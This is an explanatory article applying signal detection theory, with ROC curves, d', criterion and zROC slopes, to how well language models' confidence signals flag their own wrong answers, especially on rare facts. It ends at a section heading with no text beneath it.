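# Signal detection analysis of where language model self-monitoring breaks down

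## The problem: knowing when not to answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions by predicting text one piece at a time, and their false answers are as fluent as their true ones. Self-monitoring is a model's capacity to produce a signal that tracks whether its own answer is correct. The signal can simply be a number that tends to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones, and the term doesn't imply awareness. Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists developed over seven decades of research on perception, provides a way to measure such a signal. It separates sensitivity, which is how well the signal distinguishes right answers from errors, from the criterion, which is the threshold for answering rather than declining.

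Suppose a user asks a model where two people were born. The model answers Chicago for Barack Obama and Portland for Brenda Johnston, a name it has learned almost nothing about. Both answers are wrong, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the pair to illustrate two routes to an error. Many users would catch the mistake about Obama, who was born in Honolulu. Hardly anyone would catch the one about Johnston, because nothing in the wording marks it as a guess. A model that makes both mistakes can still be safe to use, but only if something besides the text of the answer indicates that it may be wrong, such as a low probability or a different reply when the user asks again. Any such graded quantity is an error signal, and by convention higher values mean more confidence.

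### What abstention is for

Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the question to a person or a search tool. One reason to abstain is honesty towards users. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) ties honesty to self-knowledge, since a model that can recognise what it does not know can reply "I don't know" instead of asserting a falsehood. Users need this most when they are least able to check the answer. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that people without expertise in a subject are worse at judging the expertise of others, so a long or unhedged answer may sway them more than it should. This is a particular concern in medicine and law, where rare specialist terms are common, as Jung and Gonen (2026) observe in *PHANTOMBENCH*, and where users rely on the model because they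 lack the expertise themselves.

Abstention also lets an organisation use a model for the questions it answers reliably and send the doubtful ones to staff. The same choice comes up in agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by calling tools and acting on the results. An early error carries into every later step, so Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, consider when an agent should defer, re-plan, ask or stop.

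Models do not abstain well by default. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues attribute this kind of guessing to how developers score models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for an error or an "I don't know". If a guess has a chance *c* of being right, guessing earns *c* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a model tuned to such tests will guess however small *c* is.

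A model that refused every question would make no errors, but it would also be useless. Abstention helps only if the model declines mainly the questions it would get wrong, which requires a signal of when it is likely to err.

### Five kinds of error signal

Common signals differ in how much access to the model they require. Two need only its output text.

A **stated confidence** is a number that the model writes on request, such as "70%". It is easy to get from any chatbot, but it is coarse. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites a finding that more than 78% of such responses on a 0–100 scale are one of three round numbers, which leaves few places to put a threshold.

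**Agreement between repeated samples** is how often a model's replies match when it is asked the same question several times, with some randomness in the output. A refined version, semantic entropy, groups replies by meaning, so that "Honolulu" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" count as one answer. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which semantic entropy beat raw token probabilities at detecting false answers. Each sample requires a full extra run of the model. Checking agreement would have flagged the three birthdays immediately, but it would not catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time, such as "Chicago".

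Two more signals require access to the probabilities that the model gives to its own output. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each one a probability given the text before it. The **token log-probability** of an answer is usually the average over its *L* tokens:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

where $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability of token *i* after everything that precedes it. Complete certainty scores 0, and a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 scores about −0.40. This number is a by-product of writing the answer, so it costs nothing extra. Cacioli is careful to call it a measure of fluency, which depends partly on the quality of the answer and partly on the model's habits of phrasing. A correct answer in unusual words can therefore score low.

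**P(True)** is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model proposes an answer, then judges in a second query whether that answer is true or false, and the signal is the probability it assigns to "true". The researchers found that this worked better when the model saw many of its own samples before judging one of them.

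A **probe** needs the most access. It is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes on the way to an answer. Researchers train it on answers already marked right or wrong. In the Anthropic paper, researchers also trained models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know", before producing an answer. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

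Nobody has settled which signal is best. Steyvers and Peters conclude that token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists comparisons with conflicting results, including one that favours token probabilities for less common questions. It also shows that which signal performs better can depend on how the comparison is set up, even when the answers are identical. A result about one signal is therefore weak evidence about another, which matters a good deal when asking whether "self-monitoring" fails on rare facts.

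### Why rare facts bring more errors

Knowledge rarity is how seldom a fact or its subject appears in training text. Researchers usually estimate it from Wikipedia page views or from counts in a text corpus, both of which are only proxies. The distribution is extremely lopsided. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) looked at about 41,000 rivers with English Wikipedia pages and found that the 81 most popular received a third of all the page views, so nearly every river is rare by this measure.

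Two studies from 2022–23 established that models are less accurate on facts that appear less often in their training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% to above 55% as the count went from 10 to 10,000. Two checks count against the explanation that questions about rare things are simply harder. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. When the team deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a smaller model from scratch, its accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had been well documented.

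*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects whose popularity is measured by page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, accuracy ranged from 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters to 19% for the much larger GPT-3. Increasing model size improved accuracy mostly on questions about popular subjects.

Part of the reason is statistical. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them from its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after that training.

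The strongest language models now store most rare facts but often fail to recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the answer. To test recall, they asked plain questions in different wordings and in both directions. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular fifth. Among the stored facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting the model write out intermediate reasoning first cut that recall gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

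So models are still less accurate on rare facts, but an error on a rare fact need not mean that the model has stored nothing about it. This probably makes errors harder to detect. A missing fact might be recognisable as missing, whereas a fact that the model has stored but cannot retrieve could look much more like one it knows.

### Why calibration does not answer the question

Researchers usually grade a confidence signal by its calibration. A signal is well calibrated when its values match the share of correct answers, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. The standard summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

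Cacioli compares two imaginary models. Model A states 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. Model B is right 80% of the time, and it states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 88%, which is too high, and its calibration error is 16 points. B is still the better model to use, because withholding every answer below 80% confidence removes all of its errors and none of its correct answers. Any threshold applied to A withholds either every answer or none, because its confidence never changes.

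B's defect is also easier to repair than A's. Relabelling B's 95% as 100% and its 60% as 0% makes it perfectly calibrated, but no relabelling will help A, because its numbers don't distinguish one answer from another.

Average calibration can also hide poor performance on rare subjects. Suppose model A answers 900 questions on common subjects and 100 on rare ones, and gets 95% of the common ones and 45% of the rare ones right. It is right on 900 of the 1,000 questions overall, so its constant 90% confidence is still perfectly calibrated, even though it gets most of the rare questions wrong.

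Real signals are better than A's, but not by enough to make calibration a sufficient test. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated signal whose ability to separate right answers from wrong ones was at the lower end of the range they found in the literature. A quarter of the model's answers were wrong, and reducing the error rate to 5% by abstaining meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. Calibration also doesn't ensure that a model makes few errors to begin with. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derives a minimum rate of false statements for calibrated models even under ideal conditions.

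### Three ways to fail on rare facts

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 common questions correctly, and its confidence threshold lets through 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the errors. Users then see 640 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, or one error in every 17 answers. If the questions shift to rare subjects and far more errors get through, at least three different things could have gone wrong.

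The confidence signal may no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. If right and wrong answers about obscure people have the same spread of confidence, the threshold lets through an equal share of each. Moving the threshold then changes how often the model answers, but not the fraction of its answers that are wrong. Only a better signal or a search tool would help.

Or the signal may still rank right answers above errors while the threshold is in the wrong place. Perhaps confidence is generally higher on rare subjects, so nearly every answer passes a threshold set on common ones. Confidence could equally be lower, in which case the model refuses questions it would have got right. Moving the threshold would fix either problem.

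The remaining possibility is that the model makes more errors, while the signal and threshold work as well as before. Suppose the model gets only 200 of 1,000 rare questions right, close to GPT-3's accuracy on the least popular part of PopQA. The same threshold still passes 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the errors, but that is now 160 of each, so half of the answers users see are wrong.

The long-tail studies show that accuracy drops, and a drop in accuracy is enough to cause this last failure without the other two. It is not evidence that the signal itself has weakened. Distinguishing the cases requires measuring the pass rates for correct answers and for errors separately, at more than one threshold. Plotting one rate against the other gives the ROC curve.

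## Separating sensitivity from criterion with the ROC curve

ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, and ten answers are enough to show how the curve works. Suppose a model says where ten people were born, and someone checks each answer. Sorted from the highest confidence to the lowest, the results look like this:

| Confidence | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
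|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

If the model gives only the answers above some threshold and declines the rest, the hit rate, *H*, is the share of all correct answers that lie above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of all errors that lie above it.

| Threshold | Correct answers above it | Errors above it | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
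|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.70 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 adds two correct answers and no errors. Lowering it further to 0.50 adds two errors and no correct answers.

### Drawing the curve and finding its area

The false-alarm rate goes on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that no answer passes. The threshold then drops past one answer at a time. Each correct answer moves the curve up by a fifth, and each error moves it right by a fifth. Here the curve goes up two steps, right one, up two, right two, up one, and right two, ending in the top right corner, where every answer passes.

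If every correct answer had higher confidence than every error, the curve would go straight up and then straight across. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, any threshold would pass about the same share of correct answers as of errors, and the curve would stay near the diagonal.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. Each step to the right adds a strip 0.2 wide and as tall as the hit rate at that point. The five strips have heights of 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.80. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) describes the same quantity as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. The table gives 25 pairs of a correct answer and an error, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in 20 of them, which is again 0.80. A signal that doesn't distinguish correct answers from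 errors scores 0.5.

The area under the ROC curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so poor calibration doesn't lower it. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) give the example of a model that reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every error, and still scores a perfect 1.

A coarse signal gives few points on the curve. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, show how to build a curve from a four-point rating scale. Each boundary between neighbouring ratings serves as a threshold, giving three points between the corners. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), the model judges its own answer with a yes or no, which gives a single point. Many curves pass through one point, so any estimate of sensitivity from it depends on an assumption about the curve's shape.

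### Sensitivity and criterion as two numbers

Signal detection theory describes a point on the ROC curve with two numbers, *d'* for sensitivity and *c* for the criterion. The usual formulas assume that confidence values follow a normal distribution for errors and another, equally wide but centered at a higher value, for correct answers. If the widths differ, a related index called *d_a* replaces *d'*.

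The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.5) is 0. Similarly, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The two definitions are:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Both formulas follow from placing the centre of the errors at 0 and the centre of the correct answers at *d'*, with the standard deviation as the unit. A threshold at *t* then gives z(F) = −*t* and z(H) = *d'* − *t*. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels *t* and leaves *d'*, the distance between the two centres. The second formula gives *c* = *t* − *d'*/2, which is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint, and is positive for a strict threshold and negative for a lenient one.

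The three thresholds in the table have *c* values of 0.55, 0 and −0.55. Their *d'* values should in theory be equal, but they are 0.59, 1.68 and 0.59 because ten answers are far too few for a stable estimate. Small samples can also produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, which have no finite *z*. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a standard correction that adds half an answer to each count and one answer to each total.

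When the assumptions hold, *d'* also determines the area under the ROC curve. Li and Steyvers give the relation as AUROC = Φ(*d'*/√2), where Φ, the inverse of *z*, turns a position back into a proportion. A *d'* of 1.68 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.88.

Four imaginary models show how the two numbers come apart:

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 11% | 1.48 | 0.49 |
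| Lenient | 89% | 40% | 1.48 | −0.49 |
| Sharp | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Blurred | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

Suppose the strict and lenient models each produce 500 correct answers and 500 errors. The strict model shows users 300 correct answers and 55 errors, while the lenient one shows 445 and 200. If showing a correct answer and withholding an error both count as good decisions, each model makes 745 of them, so a single accuracy score doesn't distinguish them. Their signals are equally good, and only their thresholds need adjusting, down if the strict model refuses too often or up if the lenient model shows too many errors. The right threshold depends on how harmful an error is compared with a refusal.

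Moving the threshold would not help the blurred model much. A threshold strict enough to lower its false-alarm rate to the sharp model's 20% would accept only 37% of its correct answers, compared with the sharp model's 80%. The blurred model needs a more informative signal, perhaps from a probe instead of token probabilities, or further training.

Real models differ in this way too. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested whether models call a tool when a request needs one and not otherwise. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most requests, including many that didn't need it.

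Dong and colleagues also found that the criterion can move with little change in sensitivity. They shifted the internal activations of four models towards acting, then trained the original models to imitate the shifted copies. On six outside benchmarks, the criterion moved towards acting in every case they scored. AUROC, which they could measure on five of the six, stayed within 0.02 of its old value. Accuracy rose where a model had been too reluctant to act and mostly fell where it had been too ready to act.

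Sensitivity was harder to improve. Training the same four models on correct labels raised their sensitivity, and raised their accuracy on new questions of the same kind by 17 to 24 points. But the training also moved the criterion, and the gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to the outside benchmarks. Li and Steyvers likewise note that improving sensitivity typically requires changing a model's design or training.

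The criterion *c* can mislead anyone comparing common subjects with rare ones, because it measures the threshold's distance from a midpoint that can move. Suppose a threshold passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of errors on common subjects. If confidence is half a standard deviation higher on rare subjects, for correct answers and errors alike, the same threshold passes 91% and 37%. Sensitivity is still 1.68, but *c* has dropped from 0 to −0.5 although the threshold has not changed. Dong and colleagues similarly note that *c* depends on each benchmark's mix of examples, so its values cannot be compared directly across benchmarks. The raw threshold is therefore worth reporting alongside *c*.

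### Type-1 and Type-2 detection

Signal detection theory grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s. Its classic text is David Green and John Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Psychophysics is the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception. In a typical experiment, a listener hears a burst of noise, sometimes with a faint tone in it, and reports whether the tone was there. Changing the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms shifts the listener's criterion without changing sensitivity. Making the tone fainter lowers sensitivity.

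The same framework applies wherever people decide on noisy evidence. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, lists recognising a face, reading a medical test and judging a defendant as examples. Hanley and McNeil (1982) illustrated ROC analysis with 109 CT scans, comparing ratings on a scale that began at "definitely normal" with each patient's true condition. These are all Type-1 problems, in which an observer tries to tell two states of the world apart. The tool-calling tests are also Type-1, because a request either needs a tool or does not.

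Type-2 analysis measures how well someone's confidence separates their correct responses from their errors. A radiologist's ability to tell diseased scans from healthy ones is Type-1 sensitivity, whereas a Type-2 analysis would test whether the radiologist is right more often when confident. Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner drew this distinction in 1959, and Galvin and colleagues worked out much of the mathematics in 2003.

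Factual question answering calls for the second kind of analysis, because the only natural way to divide the model's answers into two groups is by whether they are correct. The question of where Brenda Johnston was born has thousands of possible answers, and it doesn't come in versions with and without a signal. As Cacioli points out, the model always produces some answer rather than choosing between two options. For the same reason, meta-d', a popular measure that compares Type-2 performance with Type-1 performance, has no straightforward meaning here.

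Fleming and Lau advise against common measures of the correlation between confidence and correctness because these measures mix sensitivity with the criterion. For example, a person too modest to call any answer "high confidence" would show no correlation, however well they could sense their own errors.

Fleming and Lau also advise against using *d'* for Type-2 data. In a two-choice task, the person picks an option based on which side of a boundary the evidence falls. Suppose the evidence for each option forms a bell curve. The boundary cuts each curve into a large piece, where the person is right, and a tail, where the person is wrong. *d'* assumes bell curves, but neither piece is one. They treat AUROC as safer because it assumes nothing about the shapes.

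Open-ended questions have no such boundary, and whether bell curves describe the confidence values must be checked against data. Cacioli found that they fitted well for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In *No Special K!*, Higham (2007) gave people questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, and took marks off for wrong answers. From their confidence ratings, Higham concluded that two bell curves of equal width described their Type-2 performance better than the all-or-nothing threshold implied by the test's scoring rule.

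### What the area leaves out

AUROC summarizes performance across every threshold, but a working system uses only one. The strict and lenient models above both have an AUROC of 0.85, although one lets through almost four times as many errors as the other. Cacioli's first argument for estimating the criterion separately is that models with identical AUROCs can need different repairs.

The area also does not show the shape of the curve. Two signals can both have an AUROC of 0.80 while, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the first passes 55% of the correct answers and the second only 32%. This happens, for example, if confidence varies twice as much among correct answers as among errors for the first signal and equally for the second. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the second signal does better, passing 88% of the correct answers compared with 83% for the first. An organisation that can tolerate very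 few errors should prefer the first signal, but it could not tell this from the areas alone.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate, *p*, which is the share of answers that are correct before any abstention. The hit rate is calculated only over correct answers and the false alarm rate only over errors, so the curve stays the same whatever the proportion of each. This makes AUROC useful for comparing signals, but we can't predict from AUROC alone how many of the answers users see will be wrong. That is how the share of errors could rise from one in 17 on common subjects to one in two on rare ones with no change in the signal.

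Harder questions can still lower AUROC in another way. Fleming and Lau describe a person who guesses between two options with no information. Half of the guesses will be right by luck, and the person has no way to tell them from the wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean found a pattern consistent with this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They gave the models three two-choice tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. AUROC differed between tasks and rose and fell with Type-1 sensitivity, but a measure that adjusts for task performance did not differ significantly.

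Something similar could happen with rare facts, where lucky guesses may make up more of a model's correct answers. A lower AUROC on those questions would hurt abstention, because a threshold would separate right answers from wrong ones less well. But it would not by itself show that the model makes worse use of the information it has.

### When the observer creates the stimulus

One objection is that a language model is not an observer in the usual sense, because it both writes the answer and supplies the confidence, whereas in a listening experiment the researcher decides whether to play the tone. Whatever makes the model produce a wrong answer may therefore also make that answer look probable.

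Cacioli's first study found evidence of this. It measured the log-probability that three models gave to reference answers and to their own errors. In most conditions this signal hardly separated the two, with a sensitivity near zero. When randomly chosen wrong answers replaced the models' own errors, sensitivity rose to between 1.7 and 3.4. The models' own errors were unusually hard to detect because the models tended to write answers to which they assigned high probability. The near-zero result probably overstates the difficulty, because the automatic marking missed about 30% of correct answers and counted some of them as errors.

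Cacioli's reply to the objection is that signal detection theory is used here to measure performance, not to model how a language model thinks. Researchers already use it this way to study medical diagnosis and trust in automated systems. Once someone has marked a model's answers, the hit and false-alarm rates are calculated from counts, and they are equally valid however the model produced the answers.

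People also judge their own answers. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) showed that people report memories much more accurately when they may withhold an answer than when they must always give one.

The reply is convincing for a fixed set of answers. It is weaker when a researcher compares two models, or one model under two settings, because the answers also change. For example, raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changes both the answers and the confidence values. *d'* could then rise because the errors are easier to spot, not because monitoring has improved. Comparing two error signals on the same set of answers avoids this problem.

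## What the zROC slope shows

When two signals have ROC curves with equal areas but different shapes, they may differ in how much confidence varies among correct answers compared with errors. Researchers estimate this by converting the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) to z-scores and plotting z(H) against z(F), which gives the zROC. If confidence is normally distributed in each group, the zROC is a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of confidence among errors divided by the standard deviation among correct answers.

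### Deriving the line

Suppose the confidence of errors has mean *m_e* and standard deviation *s_e*, and the confidence of correct answers has mean *m_c* and standard deviation *s_c*. For a threshold at *t*, the z-scores of the two rates are the distances from *t* up to each mean, measured in that group's own standard deviations:

$$z(F) = \frac{m_e - t}{s_e}, \qquad z(H) = \frac{m_c - t}{s_c}$$

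The first equation gives *t* = *m_e* − *s_e* z(F). Putting this into the second removes the threshold:

$$z(H) = \frac{m_c - m_e}{s_c} + \frac{s_e}{s_c}\, z(F)$$

This is a line with slope *s* = *s_e*/*s_c*. Its intercept, *a*, is the distance between the two means in units of the correct answers' spread. Changing the threshold moves a point along the line without changing the line. *Three regularities of recognition memory* (Hilford, Maloney and colleagues, 2015) states the same result for memory tests, with unstudied items in place of errors and studied items in place of correct answers.

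When the spreads are equal, the slope is 1 and the intercept is *d'*. When they differ, *d'* is ambiguous because there are two standard deviations to choose from. The index *d_a* uses the root mean square of the two:

$$d_a = \frac{m_c - m_e}{\sqrt{(s_c^2 + s_e^2)/2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\; a$$

If we draw a correct answer and an error at random, the correct answer's confidence minus the error's has mean *m_c* − *m_e* and variance *s_c*² + *s_e*². AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so AUROC = Φ(*d_a*/√2).

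Calculating *d_a* from a single point requires the slope, *s*, because the intercept is z(H) − *s* z(F). In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli instead gives *s* z(H) − z(F), which would be right only if *s* stood for the reciprocal of the slope. The error matters whenever the slope is not 1. On a line with a slope of 0.8 and a true *d_a* of 1.19, the printed formula gives 1.61 at a false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.95 at a rate of 50%. Cacioli's later paper correctly uses the intercept.

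### Equal areas, different slopes

Consider two signals that both have an AUROC of 0.80, and therefore a *d_a* of 1.19. One has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 1.08. The other has a slope of 1.3 and an intercept of 1.38. The equation of the line gives the hit rate at any false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate with s = 0.8 | Hit rate with s = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 5% |
| 5% | 41% | 22% |
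| 10% | 52% | 39% |
| 27% | 72% | 72% |
| 50% | 86% | 92% |
| 80% | 96% | 99% |

The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 27%. The signal with the lower slope does better at stricter thresholds, by up to 19 percentage points, while the other does better at more lenient thresholds, by at most 6.

A slope below 1 means that confidence varies more among correct answers than among errors. Some correct answers have confidence that errors hardly ever reach, so a strict threshold still passes a useful share of them. Others have very low confidence, so a threshold loose enough to pass nearly every correct answer also passes many errors. When the threshold passes 96% of correct answers, the signal with a slope of 0.8 also passes 80% of errors, compared with 61% for the signal with a slope of 1.3.

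A zROC slope above 1 means that confidence varies more among errors than among correct answers. Most errors may have low confidence, but a few have more confidence than nearly all correct answers. With a slope of 1.3, one error in 100 has more confidence than 95% of correct answers, compared with one in 3,000 when the slope is 0.8 and the area under the ROC curve is the same. This difference matters for language models because Cacioli measured slopes both above and below 1.

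In theory, any slope other than 1 makes the ROC curve dip below the diagonal somewhere. For a slope above 1, the dip is at the strictest thresholds, where a larger share of errors than of correct answers would pass. In the example, only about two errors in a million have confidence that high, so the dip has no practical effect. A much steeper slope, or a smaller distance between the means, would move the dip to thresholds that a cautious organisation might use.

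Comparing signals requires both the slope and *d_a*, because the slope doesn't measure how good a signal is. A nearly useless signal and an excellent one can both have a slope of 0.8.

### When the line bends

The zROC is straight if a single order-preserving transformation of the confidence scale makes both groups normal, because the ROC curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. Token log-probabilities can't be exactly normal, since they cannot exceed 0, but their zROC can still be straight. The slope is then the ratio of the standard deviations on the transformed scale, which can differ from the ratio for the raw log-probabilities.

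No stretch will work if there are two kinds of error. Suppose confidence among correct answers has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Nine in ten errors come from a distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of 0, and the rest come from the same distribution as the correct answers. The model might be guessing in most cases, but in a few it might give a wrong answer that it strongly associates with the subject, as it may associate "Chicago" with Obama.

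At strict thresholds, nearly all the errors that pass belong to the confident tenth. At lenient ones, most belong to the other group. The zROC therefore bends:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 1.7% | −1 | −2.12 |
| 2 | 50% | 7.0% | 0 | −1.47 |
| 1 | 84% | 23% | 1 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 98% | 55% | 2 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 99.9% | 86% | 3 | 1.07 |

Between the two strictest thresholds the slope is about 1.5, and between the two most lenient it is about 1.1. Fitting a line to the three lenient points would give a slope of 1.1 and suggest that the spreads were almost equal. Extended to a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, that line predicts a hit rate of 31%, nearly twice the true 16%.

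A line fitted to all the points would also misdescribe the errors as one broad group, when they form two groups, each no wider than the correct answers. Raising the threshold can't filter out the confident tenth of errors, because they have the same distribution of confidence as the correct answers. The false-alarm rate therefore never falls below a tenth of the hit rate. With two equally wide bell curves, a strict enough threshold could make the false-alarm rate an arbitrarily small fraction of the hit rate.

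Jang, Wallsten and Huber (2012) note in *A Stochastic Detection and Retrieval Model for the Study of Metacognition* that a bend can also come from people applying their confidence scale inconsistently from one trial to the next. A fixed cutoff on token log-probability avoids this problem because a program applies it identically every time, but confidence that the model states in words might not.

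A straight zROC doesn't prove that the distributions are normal with different widths either. *Extreme-Value Signal Detection Theory for Recognition Memory* argues that psychologists use the normal distribution more for historical convenience than because theory requires it. It proposes the Gumbel distribution of minimum values, which has a longer tail on the low side. Two such distributions of equal width, one unit apart, give a nearly straight zROC with a slope of about 0.74. A researcher who assumed normal distributions would wrongly conclude that the widths differ.

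### Where the slope comes from in human memory

Most of what researchers know about zROC slopes comes from experiments on recognition memory. Participants study a list of words, then see a longer list that mixes them with new ones. They rate each word, often on a six-point scale, from "sure old" to "sure new". Calling a studied word old is a hit, and calling a new word old is a false alarm. The slope is therefore the spread of memory strength among new words divided by the spread among studied words.

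In *Testing global memory models using ROC curves* (1992), Ratcliff, Sheu and Gronlund found that the spread for new items was about 0.8 of the spread for studied items. This contradicted the leading theories of memory at the time, which predicted either nearly equal spreads or a studied-item spread that grew as memories became stronger. Most later experiments also found a larger spread for studied items. *Greater target or lure variability?* (Chen, Heathcote and colleagues, 2023) reports that nearly all recognition studies find slopes below 1, commonly around 0.80.

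Chen and colleagues cite some exceptions. In studies of eyewitness line-ups, new faces varied more than the culprit's, and a short-term memory task with striped patterns gave slopes of 1.1 to 1.3. Chen and colleagues tested whether faces or short lists explained these results, and found slopes below 1 in every condition. In their first experiment, the slope averaged 0.68 for words and 0.88 for faces. Each participant rated 768 items per condition, because a stable slope requires many observations.

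One explanation for the usual pattern is that studying strengthens some words more than others, depending on attention and on the word itself, so strength is more spread out among studied words than among new ones. Attempts to confirm this have had mixed results. In *Does variability in recognition memory scale with mean memory strength*, Spanton and Berry (2022) varied how much the words differed from one another, and separately weakened memory by making participants judge spoken digits while studying. In the first experiment, only the strength of memory affected the spread. They conclude that the spread grows with average strength, and that the role of differences in encoding remains uncertain.

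The dual-process account explains the slope without unequal spreads. Yonelinas (1994), in *Receiver-Operating Characteristics in Recognition Memory*, proposed that people sometimes recollect having studied a word, and otherwise judge by how familiar it feels. Ashby (2024), in *On using the fixed-point property of binary mixtures to discriminate among models*, writes the account as two equations:

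$$H = p + (1-p)\,\Phi(\mu - t), \qquad F = \Phi(-t)$$

Here *p* is the chance of recollecting a studied word and *μ* is the average gain in familiarity from studying it. Familiarity has the same spread for old and new words. Recollection adds hits even at the strictest threshold, which raises the left side of the ROC curve.

The two accounts are hard to distinguish using ratings. If people recollect 30% of the studied words and familiarity rises by one standard deviation, the dual-process equations give a slightly curved zROC. A straight line fitted to thresholds of 2, 1, 0 and −1 has a slope of about 0.8, the same as if the studied words had a standard deviation 1.25 times that of the new ones. The curve becomes obvious only when recognition depends mostly on recollection.

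Researchers have therefore looked for tests in which the accounts make different predictions. *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory* (Jang, Wixted and Huber, 2009) fitted each account jointly to ratings of single words and to choices between an old word and a new one. The unequal-variance account fitted best after a penalty for the number of parameters. *Recognition Receiver Operating Characteristic Asymmetry* (Dobbins, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion with a task in which people picked the new item from three. A more asymmetric ROC should go with worse performance on this task if memories of studied items are merely noisier, because some old items will look new, but with better performance if people recollect more of the studied items. Two experiments supported the recollection account.

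The dispute also affects how to interpret a slope measured in a language model. A slope of 0.8 could come from one broad distribution of correct answers, or from a mixture of answers the model retrieves reliably and answers it barely knows. The slope alone can't distinguish these cases, but the shape of the zROC at strict thresholds can help.

### Rare words and rare facts

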